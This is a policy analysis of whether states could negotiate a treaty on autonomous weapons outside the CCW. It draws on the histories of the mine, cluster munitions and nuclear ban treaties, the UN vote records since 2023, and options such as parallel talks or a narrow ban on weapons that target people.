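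Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November 2026 that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The cluster munitions talks took almost exactly that long.

States pursued the nuclear ban through the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene negotiations. After four weeks of talks, 122 states voted in July 2017 to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nine nuclear-armed states did not attend the talks.

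### Effects on members and on the powers outside

Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and the campaign's yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor*, now lists about a dozen producers. The survey recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, but more than 6,000 in 2024. Clearance work and the end of several wars contributed to the earlier fall, so not all of it can be attributed to the treaty.

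The treaty had some influence on the United States, which has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and has paid for much of the world's mine clearance. But the United States kept a stockpile of the mines and sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine.

The results for cluster munitions are similar. By the end of 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have used the weapons since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. But the treaty did help its members inside the CCW. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many cluster munitions, and this time members of the stronger treaty were able to use the consensus rule to block it.

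The nuclear ban has more than 70 members but has not eliminated any warheads, and China's nuclear arsenal has roughly doubled since 2017. None of the members had nuclear weapons to give up, whereas many armies gave up banned weapons under the other two treaties.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would fall somewhere between these cases. Many of its likely members could build such weapons cheaply, so a promise not to would constrain them. If it followed the mine treaty, they would also have to prosecute people who made banned weapons on their territory and could not help other states make them. A Brazilian or Austrian software company could not then sell a prohibited targeting function to a country outside the treaty, but Russia's drone factories would be unaffected.

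### What the General Assembly has voted for

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Its resolutions then go to the full Assembly, where the vote totals differ slightly because some states are absent or reconsider.

| Year and body | For | Against | Abstaining | States opposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
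| 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2023, plenary | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024, First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2024, plenary | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Five, including Russia and the United States |
| 2025, plenary | 164 | 6 | 7 | Six, including Russia and the United States |
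| 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026, plenary | – | – | – | Vote still to come in late November |

The vote totals have hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The next one called on the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation" but did not order more consultations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls the text extremely disappointing for not reflecting most states' wish to start negotiating a binding treaty urgently. In October 2026 the committee asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States voted for the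 first two resolutions, then changed sides.

After the Geneva conference, the ICRC urged states to "find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states", Anews reported. Those states voted for a resolution asking the CCW to negotiate, which a government can support while opposing talks anywhere else. The resolution also doesn't require the instrument to be binding.

Fewer countries give their support when the commitment is stronger. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign's strategy paper, counts 130 countries that have at some point backed a binding instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the campaign's count of more than 95 that supported a treaty at the November conference. Only 50 signed the October call for a strict mandate, and seven formally proposed to finish within a year.

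Even so, the Assembly probably has the votes to open negotiations. If 50 of the 163 states refused to support them, 113 would remain, the same number that voted in the plenary to launch the nuclear talks. It is less certain that those states would join the treaty. Of the 122 that adopted the nuclear ban, about 60% had joined eight years later. At that rate, fewer than 60 of the 95 states that supported a treaty in Geneva would join. But the mine treaty grew from 122 signatories to more than 160 members, so the range of plausible outcomes is wide.

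### The coalition and its possible hosts

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama already work as a core group. All but Belgium and Panama also belonged to the core group for cluster munitions or the nuclear ban, so their foreign ministries know how to run such a process. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that their proposal for negotiations in 2027 did not list any prohibitions. Under the proposal, negotiators would build on the experts' agreed elements. That would be a weak starting point outside the CCW, because negotiators there could return to the stronger draft that Russia and the United States cut down.

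Stop Killer Robots does the lobbying. It tracks each government's position, briefs small delegations that have no weapons specialist, and embarrasses governments that take different positions in New York and Geneva. Its members include Human Rights Watch, whose investigators can document individual strikes. Løvold reports that before the conference, the campaign said a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". The CCW then adopted roughly that kind of mandate, so the campaign has good reason to seek a treaty in another forum. In its strategy paper, the campaign says that the exact forum matters less than starting the process.

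The **ICRC** has more credibility with armies because it works in war zones and speaks to commanders confidentially. It has also drafted definitions that diplomats could put straight into a treaty. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told KPBS in *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". That objection would still apply if target recognition improved, whereas one based on error rates might not. However, because the ICRC depends on access to all sides, it would probably be more cautious than the campaign about a process that Washington and Moscow denounce.

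The UN **Secretary-General**, António Guterres, set the campaign's deadline by calling for a treaty by the end of 2026. He can raise the subject with heads of government and has diplomats and lawyers to support the talks, but he has no vote. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

The **Holy See** is a party to the CCW and can join treaties as a state does. It belonged to the core group for the cluster munitions treaty and was among the first to ratify the nuclear ban treaty. Pope Leo backed the ICRC's call for binding rules within a year, according to KPBS. His support probably matters most in Catholic countries whose governments are undecided. Papal support did not stop Poland, a largely Catholic country, from leaving the mine treaty.

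Austria is the most likely host. It sponsors the Assembly resolutions, and more than 140 states attended its 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons. A Brazilian or Mexican host would make the process look less European. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone have hosted regional meetings, and Ireland and New Zealand each hosted a round of the cluster munitions talks. Norway hosted decisive talks on both earlier bans but would accept an instrument with non-binding parts, so it may prefer to wait. Switzerland's ambassador presided over the November conference, so Switzerland has more reason than most states to defend the outcome.

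In September 2026 six governments, the ICRC and the UN human rights office co-sponsored a New York forum where ministers called for negotiations, but within the CCW, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Since the conference, Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, has called the result disappointing and promised to keep working on rules for AI weapons, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. She did not announce a conference. By late November no government was known to have invited others to separate talks, the way Canada did in 1996.

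### Where autonomous weapons differ from mines

Mines had visible victims, and a surgeon treating a child who has lost a leg in a field knows what kind of weapon was responsible. When a drone kills someone, the wreckage may not show whether a remote pilot or software chose the target. KPBS cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but adds that people still controlled them remotely, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered those attacks.

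Campaigners can argue for a ban before there are victims, as states did with blinding lasers, but that argument is getting harder to make. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the weapons are "already a reality", which makes a rule more urgent but also means that some armies would have to give up weapons they have. Evidence like that from the bomblets in Lebanon might be more persuasive. If investigators could show that targeting software mistakes far more civilian vehicles for military ones in combat than in its maker's tests, governments would have a specific failure to respond to. To show this, investigators would need the records that armies keep secret, or enough wreckage and witnesses to prove it without them.

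Autonomous weapons also differ from anti-personnel mines in military value. Armies could replace most mines with other weapons and lose little. Software that guides a drone through jamming can raise its hit rate several times over, and the next step, letting it choose the target, appeals to any army short of pilots. Most supporters of a treaty would still allow terminal guidance on a target that a person has chosen, so the ban would take away less than it might seem. But it would still stop a soldier from letting a drone that has lost its signal choose a target in an enemy trench it is passing.

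Software also makes disarmament hard to demonstrate. Members of the mine treaty blew up their stocks in front of cameras and reported how many mines they had destroyed, but even honest members of an autonomous weapons treaty would have little to show after deleting a function from their drones.

These weapons are also easier to obtain than nuclear ones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that individuals, armed groups and criminals can buy or even build some of them. Criminals won't sign a treaty, but dozens of governments that could otherwise become producers might sign one, and their police could then act against suppliers. The nuclear ban had no comparable use, because almost none of its members would have built a bomb anyway.

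### The withdrawals from the mine treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed every means of defending themselves. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine is still a member of the mine treaty but declared in July 2025 that it was suspending it. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

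The withdrawals are bad news for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The five states gave up a ban on a weapon of modest value, so they would hardly accept a ban on one they value more. They also weaken the claim that a treaty becomes permanent once enough states have joined. Negotiators could require more notice than the mine treaty's six months, as the nuclear ban does with a year, but that would only delay a government determined to leave.

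Defenders of the mine treaty reply that it still stigmatises the weapon. About 97% of its members have stayed, including many in conflict regions. Few governments lay new anti-personnel mines, legal trade in them has almost disappeared, and the states that left felt obliged to promise that they would use mines responsibly. The defenders are right that the treaty influences states outside it, but stigma restrained the United States mainly while it had little need for mines, and it did not restrain Russia. Stigma also depends on people recognising the weapon, and a photograph of a drone is not enough to accuse an army in the way that a photograph of a mine is.

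The stigma on autonomous weapons might attach more easily to a particular act, such as sending a machine to find and kill people. Public opinion offers some support. Løvold cites an October 2026 survey by Dynata and the Future of Life Institute in which 94% of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons. However, the institute campaigns for such a treaty, and "control" is vague. In November, Britain's government was still among those with reservations about a binding treaty, according to ZDFheute's *Verbot von Killerrobotern*.

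### Wait, negotiate in parallel or start with a narrow ban

Supporters could **stay in the CCW until 2028**. The main advantage is that the major military powers take part in it. Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss negotiator, told WOZ in *Killerroboter* (2026) that it is one of the last processes on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still work together, and that this has great value in itself. If the talks did produce a protocol, most of the 128 parties could join, including countries whose armies would ignore a treaty made in Vienna. More likely, the talks would produce a text that the major powers accept because it demands nothing new of them. Armies would also spend the two years buying weapons and training soldiers to rely on them.

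Stop Killer Robots points out that if a majority forced a negotiating conference under the CCW's Article 8, it would be open to every state. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in November over the exclusion of states that are not parties. An open conference would answer that complaint, but adopting the protocol would still require consensus.

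**Parallel talks now** would remove it. A host could adopt a two-thirds rule, set a 15-month deadline and have a treaty by the spring of 2028. States could restore the ban on unpredictable weapons and the limits dropped in September. Some governments dislike a treaty but have not had to say so. "Some people are hiding behind Russia," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva, in remarks that ZDFheute published in German. They could not do that in Vienna, because Russia would not be at the talks.

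The seven core states would probably join first, followed by much of Latin America and many African and Pacific states. It is doubtful whether Germany and France would join. Both had joined the October call for a strict mandate, but Germany signalled during the conference that it would accept less, and Antena 3, citing *The Guardian*, lists both among the states that opposed binding rules. South Africa supports negotiations but does not want them outside the CCW. The United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey would almost certainly stay away, and Ukraine could hardly accept limits that Russia refused. The United States and Russia have done little in Geneva so far, and separate talks would give them an excuse to do even less there.

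A **narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people** would be quicker to negotiate than a broader treaty. Most governments have already accepted wording similar to the ICRC's in the mine treaty. Because armies could keep their missile defences, anti-radar munitions and drones that search for tanks, some European states with arms industries might join a narrow ban even if they rejected a broader one. The public is also probably most disgusted by machines that hunt people.

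The narrow ban would leave much of the problem unsolved. A drone could still search a road for trucks and kill the drivers, including civilian ones if it misidentified the vehicle. A government might also decide that the narrow ban is enough. In Ukraine, infantry are a main target of drones, so both armies would have a strong reason to refuse, and the states that left the mine treaty have already rejected a similar rule. Fewer armies admit to having weapons that target people than to having ones that attack vehicles, but that advantage will not last. Stop Killer Robots wants this ban as part of a full treaty and may oppose postponing the rest.

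These strategies can be combined more easily than their advocates suggest. The core group can attend every CCW session while Austria or Brazil circulates a draft treaty to interested governments. The first part of the draft would ban targeting people, and the second would limit other weapons. A credible alternative to the CCW would give the United States a reason to make concessions in Geneva, since it could influence a text negotiated there but not one written without it, though Russia might not care. The threat of a separate treaty works only if a government has already agreed to host the negotiations, and so far none has.

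Early preparation is important because the First Committee votes around the start of November, and the CCW's annual meeting usually comes later that month. If supporters wait for the 2027 meeting before they judge the experts' draft, they will miss that year's vote, and the Assembly could not open negotiations until 2029. They could avoid the delay by proposing a resolution in October 2027 to convene a conference in 2028 unless the CCW agrees to negotiate first.
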